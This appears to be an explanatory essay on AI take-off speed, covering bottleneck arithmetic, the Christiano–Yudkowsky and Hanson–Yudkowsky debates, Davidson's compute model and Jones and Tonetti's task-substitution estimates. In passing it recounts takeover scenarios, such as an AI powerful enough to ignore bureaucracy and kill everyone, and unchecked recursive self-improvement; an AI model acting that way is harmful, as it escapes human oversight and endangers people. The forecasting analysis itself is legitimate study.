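# Will AI progress be gradual? How to test forecasts that rely on human bottlenecks

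## What a gradual AI take-off means

Take-off is the period in which artificial intelligence (AI) goes from doing a modest share of human work to far exceeding people at nearly all of it. Forecasts of its length range from weeks to decades. Gradualists expect take-off, or its effects, to unfold slowly enough for people and institutions to adapt. Many economists and a good number of AI researchers hold this view. They usually argue that output depends on every task that goes into it, including the tasks people still have to do.

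People who expect gradual progress need not think AI is weak or overrated. Williams (2026), who leans sceptical himself, observes in *The Crazy AI People Are Directionally Correct* that the strongest sceptical arguments concern only the speed and scale of AI progress, not its direction. Both sides can therefore agree that AI will take over more of the work of building AI and will surpass humans at more and more tasks. They disagree about how fast this will happen and what might hold it back.

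### Capability, use and economic change

"Gradual" can describe at least three things: what AI can do, how widely people use it, and how much the economy changes as a result. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a 2026 study by Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues from the research organisation RAND, treats these as separate stages. A capability exists as soon as one system has it, most likely inside the company that built the system. Deployment comes once companies have built that capability into widely used products. Productivity, employment or the balance of power between states may shift measurably, but only later.

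The gaps between these stages can be long. In American manufacturing, productivity rose across the sector two to four decades after the first factories adopted electric power. Diffusion, the spread of a technology into everyday use after its invention, can also be very quick. ChatGPT reached 100 million users within two months of its launch. Neither precedent is a safe guide to AI as a whole, since opening an account is a much smaller step than reorganising a firm.

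Much apparent disagreement comes from confusing the stages. Computer scientists mostly forecast capability, and economists mostly forecast economic change. Sarma and colleagues point out that a researcher who predicts human-level AI by 2030 and an economist who predicts no major effect on jobs until 2045 may both be right. More worryingly, capability could advance rapidly inside a few laboratories while the economy barely changed, and outsiders would have little warning of what was coming. Modest improvements could also spread fast enough to change the economy a great deal.

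### Gradual and slow

A gradual AI take-off has no sudden jumps, but it can still be over within a few years. If some measure of AI capability doubles every six months, it grows at a steady rate throughout and is about a thousand times higher after five years.

Researchers have used both shape and duration to define the speed of take-off. In his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom used duration, meaning the time from human-level AI to AI far beyond it. He called a take-off slow if it takes decades or centuries, moderate if it takes months or years, and fast if it takes minutes to days. In 2018, the AI researcher Paul Christiano proposed a different test, based on how quickly the economy doubles. A take-off that starts early can still be gradual. Sarma and colleagues note that even *AI 2027*, a well-known scenario in which AI automates its own research within a few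 years, may be consistent with a gradual take-off.

In practice, gradualists claim that people will have time to adapt, and a smooth curve alone is not enough to support that claim. A smooth rise over three years might leave a legislature or a school system no time to adapt.

### Tasks and bottlenecks

The case for gradualism starts from the way economists have described work for decades, which is to divide production into tasks, the separate pieces of work that together produce an output. Farming includes tasks such as tilling the soil and planting the seed, and software development includes writing code and deciding what the program should do. *Past Automation and Future A.I.* (Jones and Tonetti, 2026) describes automation as the switch from labour to capital (machines or software) for a particular task. Combine harvesters took over threshing, and AI models are now taking over a growing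 part of coding. A human-held task is one that people still do, whether because AI cannot do it, because the law or an employer does not allow AI to do it, or because nobody has started using AI for it yet.

A bottleneck, or weak link, is a task whose slow progress limits total output, even if the task is small and the others improve quickly. *AI and Our Economic Future* (Jones, 2026) gives computing as an example. A desktop computer today gives its user about 100 million times as many transistors as people had in the 1970s, but nobody is 100 million times more productive. Calculation became almost free, but people still had to decide what to calculate and then use the answer.

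The simplest arithmetic of bottlenecks comes from computer engineering. Amdahl (1967), in *Validity of the Single Processor Approach to Achieving Large Scale Computing Capabilities*, was concerned with how much a computer gains from having many processors. Some parts of a program can run on all of them at once, while other parts have to run in sequence. If P is the share of the running time that N processors can divide among themselves, then the whole program runs faster by a factor of

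1 / ((1 − P) + P/N).

Under Amdahl's law, P/N shrinks towards zero as N grows, and the factor tends to 1/(1 − P), the limit given in UMSL's *Moore's Law*, a page of teaching notes.

The same arithmetic applies to people and machines. Suppose a job takes ten hours and AI makes nine of them instantaneous. One hour of human work remains, so the job gets ten times faster, and no further improvement in the AI will make it faster than that. The remaining human hour limits the gains well before the AI becomes instantaneous. If AI does its nine hours' worth of work ten times faster than a person, the job takes 1.9 hours. If it works a hundred times faster, the job takes 1.09 hours, so the second tenfold improvement saves less than an hour.

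*The Novelty Bottleneck* (Liang, 2026) applies this reasoning to work shared between people and AI agents. In Liang's model, the part that cannot be sped up is the fraction of decisions that are new to the agent and so need human judgement.

Amdahl's law can also count against a gradual take-off, because automation that proceeds at a constant pace can still produce most of its speed-up at the end. Suppose AI takes over one more tenth of the ten-hour job each year and does its share instantly. The job goes twice as fast after five years, five times as fast after eight, and ten times as fast after nine. In the tenth year no human work is left, and only the speed of the machines limits the job. It therefore matters a great deal whether AI really would take over the last tenth in the tenth year, which can't be worked out from Amdahl's law.

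This picture is simplified because Amdahl's law describes one fixed job. A company or an economy can respond to cheap machine work by doing more of it and relying less on expensive human work. How much this eases the human bottleneck depends on how well one task can substitute for another.

### Recursive self-improvement

AI research is itself a collection of tasks, but automating it, unlike automating farming, could improve AI itself. Recursive self-improvement means AI systems designing and building better AI systems, which then do the same. Today's systems already help build their successors in limited ways, for example by writing code. A stronger form of this loop would no longer need people. Epoch AI's *Parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity* describes the simplest version, in which AI can fully automate AI research. Better algorithms then let a company run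 more AI "researchers" on the same computing power, and the extra researchers can look for even better algorithms.

Bottlenecks can also appear inside this loop. A million AI researchers are of little use without a way to divide up a project, coordinate the pieces and combine the results. Epoch AI suggests that this could become the limiting factor if the supply of researchers grew extremely quickly.

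The British statistician I. J. Good described an "explosion" of machine-designed machines in a 1959 report, *Speculations on perceptrons and other automata*. His better-known paper, *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (Good, 1965), defined such a machine as one that can far surpass all the intellectual activities of any person, however clever. Since designing machines is one of those activities, an ultraintelligent machine could design better machines, and there would "unquestionably" be an intelligence explosion. Good expected very little delay between human-level and ultraintelligent machines. He thought it fairly probable that if anyone could build a machine of ordinary intellect, they could build an ultraintelligent one for double the money.

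The economist Robin Hanson and the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky had the fullest early debate about whether anything would slow such an explosion down, in blog posts in late 2008. *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (Hanson and Yudkowsky, 2013) reprints the posts ("foom" is their word for a very rapid take-off). Hanson's main example was Douglas Engelbart, whose team set out in the 1960s to build computer tools that would help it build better tools. The team demonstrated the mouse and working hypertext in 1968, but then lost most of its funding and never became radically productive. Hanson's explanation was that useful tools need "thousands of small insights" from a large community, as well as a few big ones. Yudkowsky replied that in every earlier case the human brain, which did the improving, had stayed the same, whereas an AI able to do AI theory could improve itself. Hanson still disagreed,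 arguing that growth always involves many loops in which one thing speeds up another, and that these usually add up to steady exponential growth because other factors mute them.

Yudkowsky wrote that his argument would still hold if the take-off lasted two years rather than days. Hanson replied that if the AI became visible after one year, the world might have a year to destroy it.

Hanson also thought that the debate belonged in economics. In *Foom Debate, Again*, a later restatement, he counted only three times in the last few million years when growth rates rose greatly, suddenly and permanently: with the arrival of humans, farming and industry. He argued that because many other new factors had appeared in that time without such an effect, another new factor should have a low prior probability of causing a fourth jump.

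Economists took up the question using existing models in which automation proceeds task by task, the first of which was published by Joseph Zeira in 1998. *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth* (Aghion, Jones and Jones, 2017) applied this approach to AI and combined it with an older observation by William Baumol. Sectors whose productivity rises quickly, such as agriculture, tend to shrink as a share of the economy, while sectors that improve slowly tend to grow. Growth may then depend on whatever is "essential and yet hard to improve". Most gradualist forecasts that rely on human bottlenecks derive from this idea.

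### The gradualist argument

With these pieces in place, the argument has three premises.

1. Automation arrives task by task.
2. The tasks that remain unautomated limit the whole.
3. Some of those tasks will stay with people for a long time.

If all three hold, AI can improve very quickly at the tasks it already does while total output or research progress grows at a pace people can adapt to.

The first premise has a long history, but it is open to dispute. In the 2008 debate, Yudkowsky doubted that anyone could build a machine to replace people in, say, biological research without also building one that could learn many other jobs. If he was right, AI might take over many tasks at about the same time. Language models partly support his view, since one model can now do many kinds of work. But it does some better than others, and the first premise depends on that unevenness. As for the second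 premise, few people deny that bottlenecks exist. The open question is how limiting they are, which economists can at least try to measure from past automation.

Fast progress in AI threatens the third premise most, because that premise is a prediction about what machines will remain unable to do. Without it, the other two premises do not rule out explosive growth. Jones and Tonetti expect gradual change under most assumptions, but growth explodes in their model once the last weak links are gone. Predictions of this kind have held up poorly in recent years. Williams recalls a 2022 tournament in which forecasters with excellent records gave AI a 2.3% chance of reaching gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025. AI reached it in July 2025. In November 2026 a mathematician working with the AI model Claude proved the Riemann hypothesis, perhaps the most famous open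 problem in mathematics. In the 1960s, Good had already seen the difficulty of predicting what machines will remain unable to do. He gave machines the advantage in routine calculation and people the advantage in imagination, but added that much of the imagination in chess reduces to routine.

The premise may still hold. Mathematical proofs are unusually easy to check, and judgement about which experiment to run may be harder to automate. People disagree about how much of AI research already runs without human involvement, and *Does it really matter if there's an intelligence explosion?* (Smith, 2026) summarises the arguments on both sides. Some tasks also stay with people because they are physical or because people want a human to do them, and better reasoning alone will not change that.

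A forecast that relies on human bottlenecks therefore needs testing in stages:

1. Decide what would count as gradual, and for which of capability, use and economic change.
2. Calculate how far unautomated tasks limit output.
3. Sort the remaining human tasks by what keeps them human.
4. Measure how much of AI research people still do.
5. See how fast other cognitive work, meaning work that a person could do entirely at a computer, has passed to AI.
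6. Recalculate economic growth on the assumption that cognitive work goes quickly.
7. Recalculate AI progress on the assumption that research judgement goes too.
8. Allow for slow adoption, and for the limits that people choose to keep.

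## Decide what would count as gradual

Forecasters use at least three tests of whether a take-off is gradual. Each test measures how long a different part of the process takes, so the same future can pass one and fail another.

### Three tests

Bostrom's test measures the time from human-level AI to superintelligence, meaning AI far beyond human level. AI Impacts, a research group, considers his slow, moderate and fast categories close to common usage. But the test leaves out any upheaval before AI matches people at everything, and by then AI may already have taken over a great deal of work.

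Under Christiano's 2018 test, a take-off is slow if world output, the value of everything the world produces in a year, doubles over a complete four-year period before it first doubles within a single year. Doubling in four years requires growth of about 19% a year. At the recent rate of about 3%, doubling takes more than twenty years, so even a slow take-off would require growth about six times as fast as it has been recently.

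The test is also easier to pass than it sounds. AI Impacts looked through estimates of past world output for times when it doubled in some number of years without having first doubled over a period four times as long. It found one case between 4000 and 3000 BC and another, most likely, between 10,000 and 4000 BC. The Industrial Revolution isn't one of them. According to figures in Tom Davidson's *Takeoff speeds report*, world output took about 539 years to double up to 1500, 223 years up to 1820, 83 up to 1870 and 33 up to 1913. Each doubling was two to three times quicker than the last, which is less than the fourfold speed-up needed to fail the test. A take-off could therefore count as slow on Christiano's test and still change the world as much as industrialisation did, in a small fraction of the time.

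Davidson's own measure comes from the same project, a 2023 study for the research funder Open Philanthropy. He measures the time from when AI could readily automate 20% of cognitive tasks to when it could readily automate all of them. He weights each task by how much people earned doing it in 2020, and he counts tasks, though people often restate the measure in terms of jobs. "Readily" means that organisations could make the change profitably within a year if they made it a priority. There must also be enough computing power to replace everyone who does the task. Cognitive tasks include the mental part of physical work, such as a plumber's decision about how to fix a leak.

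He admits that 20% is a fairly arbitrary place to start. AI might reach 5% through one success, such as driving, and at 50% it might already have transformed the economy. He estimates that AI at 20% would add about $10 trillion a year to world output if organisations used it wherever it was profitable. His central forecast is that going from 20% to 100% would take about three years.

### One future, three verdicts

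Suppose AI can readily automate 20% of cognitive tasks at the start of 2030 and all of them at the start of 2042. Eight months later, it far exceeds people at nearly everything. Regulation and slow adoption keep most of this AI out of use, so world output grows by 3% a year until the end of 2042. Then those barriers fall, and output grows by 10% in 2043, 30% in 2044 and 100% in 2045.

| Test | Result in this future | Verdict |
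|---|---|---|
| Bostrom | 8 months from human-level AI to superintelligence | Moderate (months or years) |
| Christiano | Output grows by only 52% in the four years before it first doubles in one year | Fast |
| Davidson | 12 years from 20% to 100% of cognitive tasks | Slow, at four times his central forecast |

If firms had adopted AI sooner and world output had grown by 19% a year from 2038 to 2041, the result of Christiano's test would be "slow", even though AI reached every level of ability on the same date as before. For this reason, Davidson separates the take-off of capabilities from the take-off of their impact. Impact can even take off faster than capabilities if organisations adopt advanced AI much more quickly than they adopted earlier AI.

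Davidson's forecast is near the borderline of Christiano's test. His slides, *What does a compute centric perspective say about AI takeoff speeds?*, give the median time that world output takes to double at four points before full automation: 21 years when full automation is ten years away, 8.4 years when it is five away, 2.4 years when it is two away, and 0.7 years when it is one away. Filling in the years between suggests that output would grow by roughly 80% in the four years before its first one-year doubling begins. That is slightly less than the doubling that Christiano's definition of slow requires, but four points are too few to tell whether the forecast meets it.

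Davidson's measure seems the best of the three for judging whether AI capabilities will grow slowly enough for people to adapt, because it starts while people still do most of the work. Christiano's measure is useful for tracking economic change but gives poor warning of danger because, as Davidson cautions, economic signs may appear only long after AI has dangerous capabilities.

### Christiano's argument

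Christiano explained in a 2018 essay why he expected a slow take-off. Yudkowsky and Christiano (2021) discussed the essay in a long online exchange. Yudkowsky first objected to it passage by passage, and then the two argued directly.

Christiano argues that before anyone builds an incredibly intelligent AI, someone will probably build a slightly worse one, which would change the world almost as much. The most powerful systems would then arrive in a world that was already changing very quickly. On this view, a slow take-off means that AI matters sooner, because it has large effects before superintelligence arrives.

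The incentive to invest early strengthens the argument. Christiano reasoned that if it were worth raising some sum to train an AI that could take over the world, it would almost certainly have been worth raising half as much six months earlier to train one that could merely transform it, because the earlier investor would make enormous profits for those six months. He thought other supposed sources of a sudden jump would follow the same pattern. He expected an AI that is mediocre at improving itself to come before one that is great at it. He also expected AI that organisations adopt at a moderate pace to come between today's AI, which they adopt slowly, and very powerful AI, which they could adopt quickly.

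People also fill the gaps that AI leaves. If a science or an industry depends on a hundred tasks and AI can do five of them, people do the other 95. Later AI does 15 and people do 85. Work speeds up throughout, and there is no single day when machines take over from people. Christiano expected progress to stay gradual even when people finally left a process, because by then they would be improving its output only modestly, so their departure would not suddenly speed it up.

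In 2021 Christiano made the same point about AI research. He expected AI to overtake human researchers when it was roughly as fast as they were, rather than only once it could double its own abilities in ten seconds. He guessed that AI might then take about a year to become twice as impactful. Once AI had doubled the speed of the whole field, the next doubling might take six months and the one after that three. If every later doubling also took half as long as the one before, all the doublings from the six-month one onwards would fit within a year, so what he calls a slow take-off can end very fast.

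He also allowed for exceptions. He thought a sudden take-off very likely if people refused to use AI to speed up AI research, or couldn't for reasons unrelated to its abilities, and then one day changed their minds. According to Astral Codex Ten's *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds*, a blog post about the debate, he put the chance of a fast take-off at about one in three.

### Does gap-filling make the ending smooth?

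Amdahl's law gives a simple way to check. If machines do their share of a job instantly, the speed-up is one divided by the share that people still do. The table compares the earlier example, in which machines take over another ten percentage points of the work every year, with a schedule in which the share left to people halves every five years.

| Years from start | Ten points a year: automated | Speed-up | Halving every five years: automated | Speed-up |
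|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 50% | 2 | 50% | 2 |
| 8 | 80% | 5 | 67% | 3 |
| 9 | 90% | 10 | 71% | 3.5 |
| 10 | 100% | No human limit | 75% | 4 |
| 15 | 100% | No human limit | 87.5% | 8 |

Both schedules reach the same speed-up after five years, so someone who looked only at the total so far couldn't tell them apart. After that, the speed-up on the halving schedule keeps growing by about 15% a year, doubling every five years for as long as the pattern lasts. On the ten-point schedule, it grows by 25% in the sixth year and 100% in the ninth.

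The ten-point schedule passes Christiano's test if we treat the speed-up as world output. The speed-up doubles from 1.25 to 2.5 between the second and sixth years, and its first one-year doubling begins only after year eight. Any schedule that automates the same number of points each year will pass, provided the whole process takes at least four years. The calculation is therefore consistent with Christiano's claim that large effects come first, but it contradicts his claim that nothing dramatic happens when the last people leave, at least if machines do their share instantly.

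Progress could still be abrupt even if automation slowed somewhat near the end. A technical note by Coefficient Giving, a funder, models the automated share as an S-curve, which rises slowly, then quickly, then slowly again. If the curve runs from zero to 100% in ten years, its formula gives 90% automation after eight years and 96% after nine. The speed-up would be nearly tenfold after eight years and about 25-fold after nine, and after ten years there would be no human limit at all. The S-curve therefore ends even more abruptly than the straight line. The note also allows for a ceiling on automation. With a ceiling of 90%, the speed-up could never exceed tenfold. Holden Karnofsky's blog Cold Takes similarly argues that forecasts of transformative AI depend on extreme levels of automation, because automating almost everything could have far less effect than automating everything.

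Christiano has a good reply to this arithmetic, which is that machines don't do things instantly. Suppose people still do the last hour of a job, and AI takes over once it can do that work in 59 minutes. The handover only shortens the job from an hour to 59 minutes, and after that the job speeds up only as fast as the AI does.

This works when AI had been too slow or too expensive to do the task, but not when it was already fast and people didn't trust it or the law didn't allow them to use it. For example, an AI that can draft a legal opinion in one minute may be too unreliable for anyone to use. When it becomes reliable enough, the time the task takes falls from an hour to a minute in a single step. Many of the tasks today's AI can't yet do seem to be like this, since language models already write far faster than people.

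Firms may also adopt AI in jumps even if it improves smoothly. Marginal Revolution's *O-Ring Automation* (2026), the abstract of an economics paper, describes a model in which the qualities of the tasks multiply. If a product needs ten tasks and a worker does each at 95% of full quality, the result is only about 60% as good as it could be. When a machine takes over one task, the worker has more time for the others and does them better. That changes how much the firm would gain by automating those tasks too, so it may be best to automate several at once or none.

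So task-by-task automation stays smooth to the end only if the last tasks are automated slowly, or if machines are barely faster than people when they take over those tasks. We can infer little about either condition from the number of tasks AI has already taken over.

### Yudkowsky's objections

Yudkowsky argued that a small difference in technology does not imply a small difference in effect. Chimpanzees have most of the brain machinery that humans have, but they have not gone 10% of the way to the Moon. AlphaGo, the DeepMind program that beat the best human Go players, added only a little innovation to earlier AI but still broke the trend in Go performance. No company had 95% of Amazon's ideas and a tenth of its value.

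Christiano answered the chimpanzee example by arguing that evolution hadn't selected for the ability to do science, and that traits nobody is optimising for can change abruptly. AI developers do optimise for usefulness, so he argued that it should rise more steadily. Yudkowsky replied that a few changes to a chimpanzee-like brain still produced a mind that could master fields its ancestors had never met, so such designs are possible. Christiano thought AlphaGo was much less of a break in the trend than Yudkowsky believed, and that large jumps are easier in areas where people have spent little money. He expected the industry to have invested trillions of dollars by the time AI could take off. Neither of them could settle which comparison was right, and it is easy to pick examples selectively for either side.

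Yudkowsky's argument about thresholds is harder to dismiss. In a nuclear chain reaction, each generation of neutrons produces the next. If every 1,000 neutrons produce 999 more, then after 10,000 generations the reaction has shrunk to about 1/22,000 of its original size. If they produce 1,001, it has grown about 22,000-fold. A tiny, continuous change in the reactor can therefore cause an enormous change in its output. Yudkowsky thought AI self-improvement could work this way, with a mediocre self-improver becoming a great one in days instead of years. The comparison shows that smooth progress in a technology doesn't guarantee smooth results, but it doesn't establish where the threshold lies for AI or that researchers would cross it quickly.

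Yudkowsky also rejected world output as a measure. He argued that people in 2021 could already design a vaccine in a day and that the remaining delay was bureaucratic, so an AI that designed one in an hour would make little difference. Similarly, perfect machine translation would not remove the legal barriers to trade or migration. He expected world output to stay on trend, with no four-year doubling, until an AI powerful enough to ignore the bureaucracy killed everyone.

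Yudkowsky then asked what would happen to Christiano's forecast if AI sped up every part of research except the journal editors. Christiano said that he meant the overall speed of progress, with whatever bottlenecks exist in practice, and that he would have been wrong if a human gatekeeper came to dominate permanently. Human bottlenecks therefore help the gradualist case by slowing the effects of AI, but they can also hurt it by suppressing the early, visible effects that Christiano was counting on as a warning. If the bottleneck then disappears, the change is sudden.

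### What keeps progress slow?

In *Foom & Doom 1* (2025), the AI researcher Steven Byrnes raised a more general challenge to gradualists. Any one source of ability, such as running an AI faster or making more copies of it, might not cause a jump, because developers would use it early to make up for weaknesses elsewhere, and something else would then set the pace. But Byrnes pointed out that this can't be true of every source. If progress is smooth, some bottleneck must let AI do impressive things but keep it short of superintelligence even after hundreds of person-years of work. He couldn't see what that bottleneck would be.

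Byrnes was thinking of a future kind of AI that works more like the human brain. He argued that language models gain their abilities quickly by imitating human writing, but this also limits them. A brain-like AI would have to work its way up to human understanding from nothing, and by the time it got there it would need little further research. He guessed that getting from the first impressive version to superintelligence would take 0 to 30 person-years of research. The whole transition would take two years at most, and might happen within a single training run. The AI could reach superintelligence before anyone had put it to much use, so people would get no warning from world output.

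That forecast depends on language models falling well short of human researchers. Byrnes expected them to remain everyday productivity aids, which is harder to believe after the mathematics they have done in 2026. Brain-like AI could also face bottlenecks. Its early versions might need a thousand times as much computing power as a brain to do the same work, and closing that gap could take years. Meanwhile, people could use the expensive versions for some tasks or combine them with language models.

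Byrnes's general challenge doesn't depend on AI being brain-like, though, and it seems right. Anyone who forecasts a smooth path should be able to name what makes it slow. Many economists point to the tasks that people still do, while Davidson points mainly to the time needed to build up computing power and improve algorithms.

### Davidson's forecast

Davidson's model uses "effective compute", which combines the computing power used to train an AI with the quality of its algorithms. If better algorithms reach the same result with half the computing power, effective compute doubles. He asks how much more effective compute developers would need to get from AI that can do 20% of cognitive tasks to AI that can do all of them.

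Davidson's best guess, based on thin evidence, was 10,000 times as much, though anything from ten times to 100 million times seemed plausible. OpenAI's language model GPT-3 took about 300 times as much training as GPT-2, and Davidson guessed that two more jumps of that size might be enough, which suggests a gap of roughly 100,000 times. Comparing brain size and intelligence across humans and animals suggested a gap of about 100 times.

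The length of the take-off is then the size of the gap divided by the speed at which developers cross it. The slides give three simple versions, counting in factors of ten:

| Case | Gap (factors of ten) | Speed (factors of ten a year) | Take-off |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aggressive | 1 | 2 | 6 months |
| Median | 3.5 | 1.3 | About 3 years |
| Conservative | 8 | 0.5 | 16 years |

In the full model, take-off is much faster when AI helps to build AI. With the best-guess inputs and no help from AI, take-off lasted about 12 years. When Davidson allowed AI to speed up research and the economy as it took over more tasks, this fell to about five. He then ran the model many times with different inputs to reflect his uncertainty about them, and got a median of about three years. Take-off lasted less than ten months in 10% of runs and more than 12 years in another 10%. He also guessed that superintelligence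 would follow human-level AI in less than a year, because human-level AI would increase the effort going into software research more than tenfold.

The model also includes gap-filling. As AI takes over tasks, people move to the remaining ones, so automating half of all tasks at least doubles output. Davidson assumed that people move without delay and that new AI comes into use as soon as it exists. Both assumptions make the modelled take-off faster than a real one would be.

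A third assumption, that capabilities improve continuously with research effort, matters more for the argument with Yudkowsky. Because the model assumes smooth progress, it can't be evidence that progress will be smooth. Astral Codex Ten similarly criticized the study in 2023 for mostly assuming away the concerns of people who expect a sudden breakthrough. The result is still uncomfortable for gradualists, because even with bottlenecks and no breakthrough, the central forecast gave people only about three years.

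### How the forecasts look in late 2026

Christiano's test has no result yet, because world output is still growing at a few per cent a year and has not doubled within four years, let alone one. One of his more specific predictions has done well. In 2021 he expected poor coding assistants, then slightly better ones, and a large speed-up in coding well before any take-off was complete. AI models have since taken over a growing part of coding through a series of visible improvements, which fits his view that weaker versions come first and already matter. Ordinary economic growth is not evidence for either side, since Yudkowsky also expected it to continue until very late.

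The test will soon be hard to meet for any forecast of a take-off that is both gradual and early. If world output were to double during 2031, Christiano's definition would require it to have doubled between the start of 2027 and the end of 2030. That would take average growth of 19% a year, starting almost immediately.

Davidson's method has held up better than his dates. He assumed that investors would "wake up" to AI's potential around 2034 and then spend far more on it. Astral Codex Ten already called this much too late in 2023, the year the study came out. Davidson's median date for human-level AI was 2043, close to what the blog described as the common expectation at the time, the 2030s or early 2040s. Sarma and colleagues report that by early 2026, the central estimates from prediction markets and models based on computing power were in the 2030s, and some leaders of AI companies expected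 human-level AI within one to four years. Researchers are more cautious. A large survey published in 2025 gave a median of 2047 for machines that outperform people at every task, though that was 13 years earlier than in the previous survey.

Nobody can yet score Davidson's forecast of a three-year take-off, because nobody has established whether or when AI passed the 20% mark. If it did so in mid-2026, his median forecast would put full automation of cognitive tasks in 2029, and the middle 80% of his simulations would run from 2027 to about the end of 2038. If human-level AI turns out to be easier to build than he thought, his model gives a reason to expect a date near the early end of that range. The gap from 20% to 100% would then probably be smaller, and developers could cross much of it by using a larger share of the world's AI chips for a single training run.

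## Calculate how far unautomated tasks limit output

To calculate how much an economy can ease its human bottlenecks by using more of whatever becomes cheap, economists need a formula for how tasks combine and estimates of the numbers that go into it. Jones and Tonetti provide both, using American data going back to 1950, though they marked their March 2026 draft as preliminary.

Jones and Tonetti build on the model by Aghion and colleagues, but they let both people and machines get better at tasks and let firms decide when to switch between them. In the earlier model, neither people nor machines improved at any given task, and automation followed a preset timetable.

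### How tasks combine

Let Y₁ be the output of the first task, Y₂ the output of the second, and so on. Total output is

Y = (α₁Y₁^((σ−1)/σ) + α₂Y₂^((σ−1)/σ) + …)^(σ/(σ−1)).

Each α weights a task by its importance. The elasticity of substitution, σ, measures how easily more of one task makes up for less of another.

If σ is above 1, enough of one task can make up for having none of the others. If σ is below 1, the power (σ−1)/σ is negative, so a task with enormous output adds almost nothing to the sum, and the scarce tasks dominate it. Every task is then essential, because even if all the others had infinite output, the remaining one would still limit total output. If σ is 0, tasks combine in fixed proportions, like the frames and wheels of bicycles, and extra wheels are useless without more frames.

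At σ = 0.5 the power is −1, and the formula becomes

1/Y = α₁/Y₁ + α₂/Y₂ + …

This is the same arithmetic as Amdahl's law, in which the times for the separate steps add up. Jones and Tonetti think σ is about 0.3, which would make scarce tasks limit output even more.

### When a machine takes over

Firms give each task to whichever is cheaper, a person or a machine. Suppose an insurance clerk costs $30 an hour and processes three claims an hour, or $10 per claim. A machine that costs $12 an hour and processes one claim an hour is more expensive, at $12 per claim. If the machine improves to more than 1.2 claims an hour, its cost per claim falls below $10 and the firm switches. A rise in the clerk's wage could also make the firm switch.

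The firm saves nothing at the moment it switches a task from people to machines, so Jones and Tonetti find that a smooth handover doesn't raise productivity by itself. The gain comes later, because the task now improves at the speed of machines instead of people. They estimate that since 1950, machines in American private business have improved at their tasks at least 3.6 percentage points a year faster than people have at theirs.

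They also calculate that if no more tasks had been automated after 1950, but machines had kept getting better at the tasks they already did, at least 87% of the growth in total factor productivity (output per combined unit of labour and capital) would have disappeared. In this model, then, better machines add little to productivity growth unless they also take on new tasks.

If the AI was already fast and cheap but nobody trusted it, the handover wouldn't be smooth, because productivity would jump when firms accepted it.

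### The gain from perfect automation

Suppose AI became infinitely productive at some tasks and everything else stayed the same. Jones and Tonetti calculate the gain from just two numbers, σ and the cost share s, the fraction of total spending that goes to those tasks.

1. In a competitive market, each group of tasks receives a share of spending equal to its share of the sum inside the brackets. The tasks that AI takes over therefore make up s of the sum, and the others make up 1 − s.
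2. When the output of the first group becomes infinite, its part of the sum falls to zero, because the power is negative. Only 1 − s of the original sum remains.
3. Applying the outer power, σ/(σ−1), to what remains shows that output rises by a factor of

(1 / (1 − s))^(σ/(1 − σ)).

The table gives this factor for several values of s and σ. A factor of 1.19 means 19% more output.

| σ | s = 2% | s = 1/3 | s = 1/2 | s = 95% |
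|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 1.005 | 1.11 | 1.19 | 2.1 |
| 0.3 | 1.009 | 1.19 | 1.35 | 3.6 |
| 0.5 | 1.02 | 1.5 | 2 | 20 |
| 0.75 | 1.06 | 3.4 | 8 | 8,000 |

Software accounts for about 2% of American output. Unlimited free software would therefore make the country only 2% richer at σ = 0.5, and less than 1% richer at σ = 0.3.

For cognitive work, Jones and Tonetti start from the roughly two-thirds of output that goes to labour and suppose that half of it pays for tasks a remote worker could do at a computer. That makes s one-third. Perfect automation of all this work would raise output by 50% at σ = 0.5 but by only 19% at σ = 0.3. (They print 18%, but the formula gives 19%.)

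Conversable Economist's *Growth effects of AI modest for a decade or two at least* (2026) also gives a figure of 19%. According to this blog post, by the managing editor of the journal that published Jones's *A.I. and Our Economic Future* (2026), one of Jones's calculations has AI replacing all cognitive labour, which it puts at 50% of economic inputs, and raising output by 19%. The formula gives this result at σ = 0.2. The two calculations both give 19% by coincidence, since one uses a larger cost share and the other a higher σ.

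With s at one-third and σ at 0.3, doubling the output of cognitive tasks raises total output by 14%, and a tenfold increase raises it by almost the full 19% that infinite output at those tasks would give. After that, even huge improvements at the same tasks would hardly show up in economic statistics.

The formula assumes that people whose work AI takes over don't do anything else. Davidson's model instead moves them to the remaining tasks, and Jones and Tonetti's simulations also let people concentrate on the tasks that are left. If all the cognitive workers moved into physical jobs and did them as well as the people already there, the physical workforce would double and, with the same amount of capital, total output would rise by about 48% instead of 19%. Many of them would do those jobs less well, at least at first, so the true gain is probably between 19% and 48%.

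The formula also gives only the size of the gain, not its timing, so even a small gain could arrive suddenly. Conversable Economist expects changes of this size to take a few decades, but that is a separate judgement about how fast AI will improve and spread. If the 19% gain arrived within three years, it would add about six percentage points a year to growth.

### How low is σ?

In the table, the gain for software is small at any plausible value of σ, but the gain for all cognitive work rises from 19% to almost 240% when σ increases from 0.3 to 0.75.

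Jones and Tonetti rely partly on studies of the elasticity of substitution between capital and labour, which measures how easily one replaces the other. One recent study they cite estimates it at 0.5 to 0.7, another at 0.4 to 0.5, and a survey of the literature argues for an average of 0.3. They treat these figures as upper limits on σ because firms also move some tasks from people to machines when wages rise, which makes capital and labour look easier to substitute for each other than tasks are.

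The argument for a ceiling is reasonable, but it leaves a wide range of values below that ceiling. In their January 2026 draft, Jones and Tonetti chose an elasticity of substitution of 0.5 and cited the same survey as support for typical estimates around that value. By March they had moved to 0.3. Peter McCluskey, who disputes their forecast, reports on his blog Bayesian Investor that a later draft used 0.2. With these three values, perfectly automating a third of the economy would raise output by 50%, 19% and 11%, respectively.

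Jones and Tonetti's other evidence is the income that businesses earn from their computers. This rose from about 3.7% of the value that American private business produces to 4.3% in the late 1990s, but has since fallen to 3.0%, even though computing power has grown enormously. When σ is below 1, their formula predicts that an input's share falls as it becomes abundant. If σ were above 1, computing's share would have grown as it got cheaper.

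This supports a value below 1 but doesn't show how far below. If σ were 0.5 and computers kept doing the same tasks, a thousandfold rise in the output of those tasks relative to everything else would cut their share of income to a thousandth of its earlier level. The actual share has fallen by less than a third since 2000. Jones and Tonetti's model can explain the difference because computers also took over new tasks, which raised their share. A σ closer to 1 could explain it too, and the income share alone isn't enough to distinguish the two explanations.

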